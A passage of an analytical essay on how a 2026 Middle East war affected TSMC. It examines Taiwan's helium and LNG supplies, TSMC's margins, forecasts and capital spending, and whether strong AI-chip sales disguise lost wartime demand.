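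The lasting damage was much smaller than the initial loss. Simorre estimated it at about 14 percent of Qatar's helium exports, which is less than 5 percent of world supply. The rest of the exports could return once Qatar restarted its other equipment and ships could leave the Gulf.

Taiwan was unusually dependent on Qatar for helium. In customs data that Simorre compiled, Qatar supplied 86 percent of Taiwan's helium imports in 2025, and the United States only about 4 percent. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Bloomberg, put Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at one-third, but that appears to be Qatar's share of the world market.

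TSMC had some protection because it recycles helium. It expanded its recycling after earlier shortages, particularly one in 2021, and Simorre reports recovery rates of up to 80 to 90 percent. A factory that recovers 80 percent buys only a fifth of the helium it uses. If TSMC bought 86 percent of its helium from Qatar, as Taiwan did overall, losing all of that supply would have left it 9 to 17 percent short at those recovery rates. The shortfall would be larger if some factories recycled less.

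Replacing that amount was easier than replacing all the helium that passed through the factories. Terry Tsao, head of the industry association SEMI Taiwan, said chipmakers could still buy helium from the United States and Canada. Air Liquide, one of TSMC's main helium suppliers, planned to draw on underground storage in Europe. Helium is also only a small part of the cost of an advanced chip, so TSMC could afford to pay much more for it.

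Smaller chipmakers were in a worse position. Liu Pei-Chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Simorre that they already faced longer delivery times and lower profits, and some had no recycling equipment. People in the industry thought a long crisis might lead manufacturers to favor their most profitable customers, leaving too few chips for cars and consumer electronics. AI accelerators would probably have been among the last products affected.

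Some analysts doubted from the start that chip production was in danger. In *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect* (2026), published in late March, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights predicted almost no effect on chip sales, because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly to shortages. Oxford Economics also saw no immediate threat in April (*Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, 2026). By mid-May, after ten weeks of war, Hutcheson had found no measurable effect on sales or production (*The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*, 2026). Ten weeks would be too short to judge demand by chip sales, but a factory without helium would have had to cut production almost immediately.

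Hydrogen and sulfur were smaller worries. TSMC buys hydrogen from several regions, as it does helium. Chipmakers clean wafers with sulfuric acid, which is made from sulfur, a by-product of oil and gas refining. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley told Bloomberg in March that a disruption in the strait "wouldn't automatically halt chip production" but could affect the supply of materials and the cost of power.

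### Taiwan's gas supply

Gas-fired plants generated 42 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, according to Energy Administration figures in the Taipei Times (2026). Their share rose to almost 48 percent in 2025, when Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor. Simorre calculated from official data that Qatar supplied 33.7 percent of Taiwan's LNG that year, enough for about 16 percent of its electricity. That is more than TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity use, which the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, puts at almost 10 percent.

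The Ministry of Economic Affairs estimated that Taiwan's gas stocks would last 10 to 11 days, according to the EIA's *2026 Taiwan Analysis Brief* (2026). Many reports on the war repeated this figure, which applies only if all deliveries stop. The closure of the strait stopped only about a third of them. If the rest kept arriving, 11 days of gas could cover the shortfall for about 33 days, provided the government was willing to empty the tanks.

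In early March, Taiwanese officials said the gas cargoes due in the first half of the month had already cleared the strait, the Taipei Times reported. Even without replacement cargoes, Taiwan could probably have kept its power stations running until the end of March by drawing down its stocks. A gas shortage was more likely in April or May, so TSMC's March revenue came too early to rule one out.

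Before stocks ran down, CPC, the state-owned company that imports Taiwan's LNG, took over American and Australian cargoes, including some meant for Japan and South Korea. Simorre suggests that those countries cooperated partly because they wanted Taiwan to keep making chips. By March 9, CPC had secured 20 of the 22 shipments it needed for March and April, according to Focus Taiwan. In early April, the economy minister said that the energy minister of a "major" LNG producer had promised to help, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from 'major' country* (2026). Bloomberg published *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026) on May 8.

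| Date of announcement | Gas secured until | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | End of March | 4 weeks |
| March 9 | End of April, except for two shipments | 7 weeks |
| April 2 | End of May | 8 weeks |
| May 8 | End of September | 21 weeks |

Taiwan could also burn more coal. The US think tank CSIS reported in *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* that Taiwan had 40 days of coal in reserve, and in early April the government asked the coal-fired plant at Mailiao to raise its output temporarily. The state power company, Taipower, applied to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant, but industry sources expected a restart to take several months to a year and a half.

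Trade data at least partly support the official account. No Qatari LNG reached Taiwan in April or May, according to S&P Global (2026), but American deliveries rose from 0.44 million tons in March to May 2025 to 1.33 million tons in the same months of 2026. The increase was about half of what Qatar had delivered from January to March.

The traders S&P Global interviewed gave figures that are harder to reconcile with the May 8 announcement. One said Taiwan needed about seven cargoes a month to replace Qatar's, or about 42 from April to September. Another's estimate implied that CPC had bought only 12 to 24 cargoes on the spot market, where companies buy single shipments. CPC may have obtained more gas from its long-term suppliers or made purchases the traders did not know about. Burning more coal would also have reduced the number of cargoes needed.

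### What TSMC said on April 16

On TSMC's April earnings call, Wendell Huang said that the company bought specialty chemicals and gases, including helium and hydrogen, from several suppliers in different regions and had safety stocks. On energy, he cited the government's statement that Taiwan had enough LNG until at least the end of May. He expected no near-term disruption from either materials or energy supplies. But he warned that some chemicals and gases would probably become more expensive, which might reduce profits, and said it was too early to estimate by how much.

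Huang did not say how long the safety stocks would last. His assurance about energy relied on the government, which had reason to sound calm before local elections in November. The assurance also extended only through the end of May, while by the earlier estimate of 97 days, TSMC would not finish a wafer started on April 16 until late July. TSMC's second-quarter forecast therefore depended partly on gas that Taiwan was still trying to buy.

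### Supply after May

In June, CPC thought LNG cargoes from Qatar, Taiwan's usual supplier, could arrive from early September if the strait reopened, according to Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*. Fighting resumed on July 8, and later that month the conflict spread to the Red Sea. Taiwan responded by bringing forward its planning for winter oil and gas, but Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*, described domestic supply as stable.

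The day after the government moved up its winter planning, a senior Taiwanese diplomat said that CPC would stop buying spot LNG from Papua New Guinea. Focus Taiwan's *Diplomatic spat sees CPC halt spot LNG purchases from Papua New Guinea* (2026) attributed this to plans to close Taiwan's representative office there. Papua New Guinea supplied 7.9 percent of Taiwan's LNG in 2025, though not all of it through spot sales. Taiwan's government probably would not have stopped these purchases if it had been desperate for gas.

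Taiwan also planned to replace Gulf gas in the long term by raising the American share of its LNG from about 10 percent in 2025 to 25 percent by 2029. In October the government confirmed that CPC would invest up to US$4.4 billion in an LNG project in Alaska and buy 6 million tons a year from it, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). That is 1.5 million tons a quarter, compared with the 1.81 million that Qatar delivered in the first quarter of 2026. Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026) quotes the economy ministry as saying that the direct route across the Pacific is an advantage. But the project was not yet producing gas, so it could not help that winter.

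TSMC's sales show no sign of a serious stoppage after the fighting resumed. TSMC (2026) reported August revenue of NT$514.81 billion, 10.1 percent more than in July. Third-quarter revenue was US$46.72 billion, about US$0.9 billion above the top of the company's forecast range, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). A few hours of lost production could go unnoticed in these totals, but a loss of several days would have been hard to miss because TSMC had little spare capacity to catch up on advanced chips.

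The risk remained in December because the conflict was still unresolved and gas for the winter was expensive. But as long as Taiwan could pay for the gas, the war was more likely to raise TSMC's costs than to stop its factories.

### The effect on TSMC's profit margins

TSMC's gross margin was higher in the second quarter than in the first, and still high in the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast | Actual gross margin | TSMC's main explanation |
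|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 63–65% | 66.2% | Cost savings, busier factories and the exchange rate |
| April–June | 65.5–67.5% | 67.7% | Cost savings and busier factories, despite more expensive factories abroad |
| July–September | 65–67% | 66.4% | Rapid growth of 2-nanometer production |
| October–December | 66% (midpoint) | Not yet reported | 2-nanometer production and factories abroad |

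The first-quarter margin could not have shown much of the war's effect on costs. Under normal accounting rules, a manufacturer includes what it spends on gas, chemicals and power in the value of its unfinished goods, and records that spending as an expense only when the goods are sold. Much of the cost of the expensive helium that TSMC used in March would therefore have reduced its profit in the second quarter. The war may have slightly helped the March margin by weakening the Taiwan dollar, in which TSMC pays many of its costs.

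The second and third quarters are a better test. On the July call, TSMC no longer warned about the prices of gases and chemicals, and nobody mentioned helium, LNG or the Middle East. Huang forecast a lower margin for the third quarter because he expected the new 2-nanometer process to reduce it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also attributed the decline to 2-nanometer chips. The margin fell by only 1.3 points, so if Huang's estimate was right, the rest of the business became more profitable.

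The war may still have raised TSMC's costs. GlobalFoundries, a smaller American foundry, expected its supply precautions to lower its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights. The same effect at TSMC would have cost about US$0.2 billion in the second quarter, reducing its margin from 68.2 percent to the reported 67.7 percent. TSMC's cost savings could easily have hidden that difference. The effect was probably smaller, because TSMC earns much more from each wafer than GlobalFoundries.

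Taiwan's government also protected TSMC from higher electricity costs. In April, power stations paid 41.58 percent more for gas, which Taipower expected to add about US$315 million a month to its costs for the rest of the year. The government said it would not pass the increase on to customers. Simorre considered this unfair because taxpayers would be subsidizing large industrial users. A proposed NT$607.6 billion budget reserved almost 70 percent for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

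Even without this help, TSMC could have afforded the extra cost. If it had paid a tenth of Taipower's additional expense, roughly its share of electricity use, its bill would have risen by about US$95 million a quarter, and its second-quarter margin would have fallen by just over 0.2 percentage points.

Some of the war's costs could take longer to appear. In July, Wei said TSMC had raised its 2026 investment budget to between US$60 billion and US$64 billion, mainly because of strong demand but partly because equipment prices had risen. He did not connect the price increases to the war. TSMC will spread the cost of the machines over several years, so higher equipment prices would have little effect on its 2026 margins.

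## What later forecasts and spending showed about demand

TSMC's March sales came from orders that customers had mostly placed before the war and could no longer cancel cheaply. The forecasts and investment plans that TSMC published from April 16 on are a better test of wartime demand, because they covered chips it had not yet started making, and a new factory would pay off only if customers still wanted its chips years later.

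### TSMC's forecasts for 2026

TSMC raised its forecast for the year at each of the three earnings calls it held after the war began. Its 2025 revenue was US$122.4 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about US$1.2 billion.

| Date | Growth forecast for 2026, in US dollars | Implied revenue | Planned capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Close to 30% | About US$159 billion | US$52–56 billion |
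| April 16 | Above 30% | More than US$159 billion | High end of US$52–56 billion |
| July 16 | Slightly above 40% | More than US$171 billion | US$60–64 billion |
| October 15 | About 44% | About US$176 billion | US$60–64 billion |

In April, TSMC slightly raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth, from "close to" 30 percent to "above" 30 percent. The change may reflect only the first quarter, when revenue finished US$0.7 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's guidance and so added 0.6 percentage points to the year's growth. But TSMC did not lower its expectations for the rest of the year. Growth of 30 percent required at least US$83.7 billion of revenue between July and December, 11 percent more than TSMC then expected for the first half. TSMC had not yet started making most of the chips it would sell in those months.

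The second-quarter guidance surprised analysts more. TSMC forecast revenue of US$39.0 billion to US$40.2 billion, with a midpoint of NT$1.255 trillion at its assumed exchange rate. Six days earlier, analysts had expected about NT$1.2 trillion, even after raising their forecasts during the war. However, if production takes about 105 days, TSMC had already started making all the chips it would sell that quarter. Analysts had underestimated its output, but not necessarily demand.

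In July, TSMC made a much larger revision, adding about 10 percentage points, or US$12 billion, to its forecast for the year. It did so even though fighting had resumed on July 8 and the United States had reimposed its blockade two days before the call. Second-quarter revenue had beaten the midpoint of its guidance by only US$0.6 billion, so nearly all of the increase was for the second half. By the same 105-day estimate, TSMC had already started the chips it would deliver until late October. It had started nearly all of them after the first air strikes, and customers had let that production go ahead.

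October's figure of 44 percent was less informative, because it follows from adding three reported quarters to the midpoint of the fourth-quarter guidance. The new information was the guidance itself, US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion. Its midpoint was about 6 percent above the consensus of US$50.35 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. That consensus was only slightly above the minimum of US$50.1 billion that TSMC's July forecast had implied for the quarter.

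TSMC usually forecasts cautiously, which explains some of the increase over the year. In the five quarters to March 2026, its revenue beat the midpoint of its guidance by 0.5 to 4.4 percent. Revenue of US$176 billion would beat the January forecast by 11 percent. Annual forecasts are harder to get right than quarterly ones, but caution alone probably cannot account for a difference of that size.

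### What Wei said about the war

On April 16, Wei said that the situation in the Middle East brought "further macroeconomic uncertainties" and that TSMC was being prudent in its planning. He then called AI-related demand "extremely robust". He attributed the latest increase in demand to AI agents, which read and write many more tokens (small pieces of text) than a chatbot answering a question.

Haas Liu of Bank of America asked what had made TSMC more confident about its investment since January. Wei cited strong demand for AI and other HPC chips, but also said that TSMC was trying to get its equipment delivered sooner. A machine that arrives in December 2026 instead of January 2027 raises 2026 spending without any new demand, so earlier deliveries may explain part of the move to the high end of the budget.

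Wei's descriptions of AI demand changed little over the following months. In July he again called it "extremely robust" and repeated, almost word for word, an April sentence about the cloud providers' "very strong signal". Such stock phrases are weak evidence of demand, since a chief executive can easily leave them in a script.

Wei became more pessimistic about consumers. In April he was "very mindful" of how expensive components might affect sales of consumer products. By July, TSMC said that consumer and price-sensitive markets "are being challenged" by component prices and economic uncertainty. In October Wei said that this was still happening and that TSMC was therefore planning cautiously for 2027, according to the transcript on Wallstreetcn. The war may well have contributed to the uncertainty, though Wei did not say how much of the weakness came from the war and how much from expensive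 memory.

### Investment in new factories

The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 investment budget rose 15 percent, from US$54 billion in January to US$62 billion in July. Its revenue forecast rose by a smaller percentage over the same months, so higher sales alone do not explain the larger budget.

Rising costs explain part of the budget increase. On the October call, TSMC acknowledged that tools, materials and labor had become more expensive, but said that most of its investment was for long-term demand, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). If costs had risen 5 percent across the January budget, the same plans would have cost US$2.7 billion more. The remaining US$5.3 billion of the increase would have gone to additional or earlier investment.

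A budget is also only a plan, and by the end of September TSMC still had a lot left to spend.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| January–March | 11.1 |
| April–June | 15.7 |
| July–September | 13.8 |
| Total so far | 40.6 |
| Needed in October–December | 19.4–23.4 |

TSMC kept its budget unchanged in October, so it presumably expected to make large payments before the end of the year. If spending falls short, investors will have to find out why, because a postponed factory could be a sign of weaker demand, while late equipment deliveries would not be.

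Some of TSMC's longer-term announcements committed it to less than they seemed to. In July, the company said it would invest another US$100 billion in Arizona, for a total of US$265 billion. When Sunny Lin of UBS asked for a timetable, Wei said it would "depend on the market situation", so TSMC could slow the investment if demand weakened. The company also credited support from US federal, state and local governments, and good relations with them may have been part of the plan's value.

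Factories with opening dates are better evidence of demand. In October TSMC added another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to its plans, with production to start in the first half of 2028. It also moved the start of production at its second Arizona factory slightly earlier, to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction around the world and expected its yearly capacity for 2-nanometer chips to more than double in 2027. If TSMC had seen its customers cutting back, it would have had many opportunities to delay some of this work.

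Analysts expected TSMC's investment to keep rising. Their average forecast for 2027 was US$75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecast US$85 billion and UBS forecast US$90 billion, Wallstreetcn reported, citing Bloomberg. TSMC said it was too early to give a figure, but that its investment from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years.

### Results through October

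Revenue was at the top of TSMC's guidance in the second quarter and above it in the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Guidance (US$ billion) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Growth on previous quarter (US$) | Year-over-year growth (US$) | Year-over-year growth (NT$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | 6.4% | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| April–June | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | 12.0% | 33.7% | 36.0% |
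| July–September | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | 16.2% | 41.2% | 50.9% |
| October–December (midpoint of guidance) | 52.3–54.3 | Not yet reported | 14% | 58% | 62% |

TSMC's sales growth in Taiwan dollars rose from 35 percent in the first quarter to 51 percent in the third, but its growth in US dollars was almost the same in both quarters. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, attributed the third-quarter gap between the two growth rates to currency movements. The Taiwan dollar was unusually strong in the third quarter of 2025, at about NT$29.9 to the US dollar, and weakened to about NT$32.0 a year later. Exchange-rate changes reduced TSMC's growth in Taiwan dollars in the first quarter and increased it in the third.

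Weak growth in late 2025 also explains a large part of the 58 percent year-over-year growth forecast for the fourth quarter. TSMC's revenue had grown only 2 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, so even moderate growth in late 2026 would look large by comparison. TSMC expected quarter-over-quarter growth to slow slightly, from 16 percent in the third quarter to 14 percent in the fourth. These quarterly rates are better evidence that sales accelerated during the war, since the third-quarter rate was more than twice the first-quarter rate.

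The press again explained the sales before TSMC did. On October 8, a week before the full results, KSL's *TSMC's third-quarter revenue surges to record, beating market forecast* (2026) attributed the increase to "surging demand for AI applications". *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026) also credited Apple's new iPhones, whose processors use TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Revenue was 2.3 percent above the average of 19 analysts' forecasts compiled by LSEG. The sales figures published in April, which were said to settle the question of wartime demand, had beaten LSEG's estimate by only 0.8 percent.

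TSMC's revenue in October was NT$586.89 billion, its highest for any month. That was 14.7 percent higher than in September and 59.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). By the 105-day estimate, TSMC started the chips it delivered that month between mid-June and mid-July, as the agreement to end the war was collapsing. 黃 (2026) noted in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* that demand for new iPhones, as well as for AI, raised revenue.

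October's sales were on course to meet TSMC's forecast for the quarter, but whether they were ahead of it depends on the exchange rate. At the assumed rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar, October provided 34.6 percent of the revenue needed to reach the forecast's midpoint. EconoTimes converted the month's sales to US$17.81 billion, which implies a rate of almost NT$33 and lowers October's share to 33.4 percent, almost exactly a third.

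### How much lost demand the shortage could still hide

If customers wanted 130 chips in March and TSMC could make only 100, demand could have fallen 23 percent without reducing sales. As capacity grows, a drop of that size becomes more likely to reduce sales. TSMC's revenue rose 30 percent between the first and third quarters. If this growth came entirely from making more chips, output rose from 100 to 130, and customers must still have wanted at least 130.

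But some of the growth came from more expensive products. In 2025, higher volume and higher revenue per wafer contributed about equally to growth. If the same was true in 2026, output rose only 14 percent between the first and third quarters, and demand could have fallen from 130 to 114.

| Demand at the start, if capacity was 100 | Largest hidden fall in January–March | Largest hidden fall by July–September, if all growth came from volume | Largest hidden fall by July–September, if half did |
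|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | None | 12% |
| 150 | 33% | 13% | 24% |

Later sales therefore rule out some losses of demand that the March figures could not, though how many depends on the size of the shortage and on TSMC's prices. A backlog of old orders could also have kept the factories busy for a while, but it would have had to last seven months to do so through the end of September. In October, TSMC said demand was still higher than supply, according to AlphaSense.

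TSMC's accounts do not suggest that it was making unwanted chips. Its inventory rose from 80 days to 87 in the second quarter, mainly because of new 2-nanometer production, and fell to 82 in the third as it shipped more wafers. Customers took three days longer to pay in the second quarter than in the first, and a day less in the third. These changes are small for a company growing so quickly.

### HPC and everything else

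Almost all of TSMC's revenue growth after the war began came from high-performance computing (HPC). The table multiplies each quarter's total revenue in US dollars by HPC's share, starting with the last quarter before the war.

| Quarter | HPC share | HPC revenue (US$ billion) | All other revenue (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 55% | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 61% | 21.9 | 14.0 |
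| April–June 2026 | 66% | 26.5 | 13.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 68% | 31.8 | 15.0 |

HPC revenue rose about 70 percent in three quarters, while revenue from everything else ended slightly lower than it began. This split fits Wei's account of strong AI demand and struggling consumers much better than total sales could. It also resolves one doubt left by the first-quarter results, that HPC sales might have grown mainly before the war, because the second and third quarters came entirely after the war began.

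If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, about 94 percent of its growth between the first and third quarters came from the 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes, which are used for the newest chips. Sales of 5-nanometer chips were almost flat, partly because TSMC was converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. The 2-nanometer process went from no reported revenue in the first quarter to 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third, but some of those sales were for the new iPhones.

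Weak phone sales may have helped HPC grow. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4 percent in the second quarter, while HPC revenue rose 20 percent. If phone makers wanted fewer wafers because the war had made their customers poorer, TSMC could have used some of the spare capacity for AI chips that customers were already waiting for. In that case the war would have reduced total demand while increasing sales of AI chips. TSMC's figures are not enough to tell whether this happened, but because it is possible, higher AI revenue does not prove that the war did no harm.

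HPC also includes CPUs and networking chips. Many of these go into AI data centers, so including them distorts a test of AI spending less than it would distort an estimate of accelerator sales.

### Evidence from the buyers

On the April call, Wei relied on what the cloud providers told him about their plans. By October, TSMC had sent its own teams to check how far construction and power supply had progressed at American data centers. Wei said the results so far were good and the cloud providers were well prepared.

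Such inspections help address the concern that buyers were stockpiling chips they could not plug in. But TSMC did not publish its teams' findings or the number of sites they visited, and construction in October depended partly on money companies had committed much earlier.

Analysts were still worried about the buyers' ability to use and pay for the chips. Laura Chen of Citigroup asked in October about data center power, recent funding problems, and shortages of memory, packaging and lasers for networking equipment. She suggested that TSMC and its suppliers might build too much if any of these held back data centers. The funding question was serious because capital expenditure was already taking up most of the largest technology companies' operating cash flow.

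The memory market also gives evidence about demand, because memory makers let prices rise during a shortage. On October 8, Samsung estimated its third-quarter operating profit at 107.4 trillion won, up 783 percent from a year earlier, and its revenue at 195 trillion won, up 127 percent, 권 reported. Those figures imply that Samsung's operating costs rose only about 19 percent, which suggests that most of the growth came from higher prices rather than from selling more products.

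If AI companies had sharply reduced their spending, memory prices would probably have weakened before TSMC's sales did. Samsung's profit therefore strengthens the case that demand was high in the third quarter, and it covers a part of the market where a shortage does not hide changes in demand. However, Samsung also sells phones, televisions and other products, and a disruption to supply would have raised memory prices even if customers' needs had not changed.

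### Why TSMC's share price is a poor guide

By October 8, 2026, TSMC's shares had risen more than 64 percent since the start of the year, and the company was worth about US$2.1 trillion, according to 권. Over the same period, the company's forecast of its 2026 revenue rose by less than 8 percent. Most of the increase in the share price must have come from larger expected profits, particularly in later years, or from investors' willingness to pay more for each dollar of profit.

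The reaction to the third-quarter results shows how difficult share prices are to interpret. On October 15, TSMC reported a net profit of NT$763.06 billion, 3 percent more than the NT$740.8 billion LSEG's analysts expected. Its fourth-quarter guidance was also well above the consensus. Yet its US-traded shares fell nearly 3 percent at one point in overnight trading. The loss shrank to 0.6 percent as investors learned the details, Wallstreetcn reported.

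Taiwan's stock market had also fallen 3.41 percent that day, one of its largest point losses ever. TSMC's results could not have caused the fall, because the company reported them after trading had closed. Headlines on Focus Taiwan show that the market was already down more than 1,500 points in the morning. Technology shares led the decline, so the first fall in TSMC's US-traded shares may have been a delayed response to the sell-off in Taipei.

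A share price can fall after good results even on a calmer day, because it already reflects the growth investors expect. TSMC also publishes its sales every month, which makes surprises less likely. By October 15, investors had known its third-quarter revenue for a week, and only the profit, the breakdown and the forecasts were new.

A share price also depends on interest rates and on how much risk investors will accept. Suppose investors expect a company to earn 110 per share next year and pay 20 times that amount, or 2,200. The company then raises its profit forecast to 112, but higher bond yields make investors willing to pay only 19 times earnings. The price falls 3.3 percent to 2,128, although the business has improved. A war that raises interest rates could therefore lower TSMC's share price even if no customer canceled an order.

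Daily share-price movements can also mislead in the other direction. TSMC's shares rose 2.24 percent on November 10, the day it published its record October sales, but investors had probably bought them before seeing the sales figures, because 黃 published those figures and the closing price together about five minutes after trading ended.

### The missing comparison with a year without war

Forecasts, investment and sales all rose while the war continued, but nobody could observe how much they would have risen in peacetime. The January forecast is the closest substitute. It was free of any knowledge of the war, but also of other events later in the year, above all the rapid growth in the use of AI agents. TSMC now expects about US$17 billion more revenue than it did in January. That surplus is a net figure:

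change since the January forecast = gains from other causes − losses from the war

If AI agents, better productivity and other changes added US$17 billion to TSMC's revenue, the war cost the company nothing. If they added US$25 billion, the war cost it US$8 billion, or about 4 percent of the revenue it could otherwise have expected. The results would be the same in both cases. Revenue would have fallen below the January forecast only if the loss from the war had exceeded all the gains.

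TSMC's limited capacity makes a large loss of revenue in 2026 less likely. If the war reduced AI demand, it would mostly have shortened the queue of orders, and would have affected sales later, when TSMC had enough capacity to fill them all.

Such a loss should show up sooner in investment plans, because they depend on demand in later years. But these plans have a similar weakness, because TSMC's equipment suppliers were also struggling to keep up. If TSMC wanted more equipment than it could get, it could have scaled back its plans somewhat without spending less in 2026. This is less of a concern because the company said in July that it saw no bottleneck to its expansion, though by October it was describing the supply of equipment as tight.

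The war could also have increased orders. In 2025, some companies bought chips early because they feared tariffs. In 2026, customers who worried about Taiwan's supplies of gas and helium had a similar reason to stockpile chips, which would have made demand look stronger than it was. TSMC's falling inventory does not rule this out, because the stockpiled chips would have been in its customers' warehouses.

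A better test would compare buyers whom the war affected differently. Neoclouds in Europe and Asia had expensive gas and trouble borrowing, while the largest American companies had cheap gas and could still sell bonds. If AI spending had slowed much more among the neoclouds, the war would be a likely cause. TSMC's results don't allow this comparison because TSMC sells the same processor to Nvidia whether the finished server goes to Virginia or Frankfurt.
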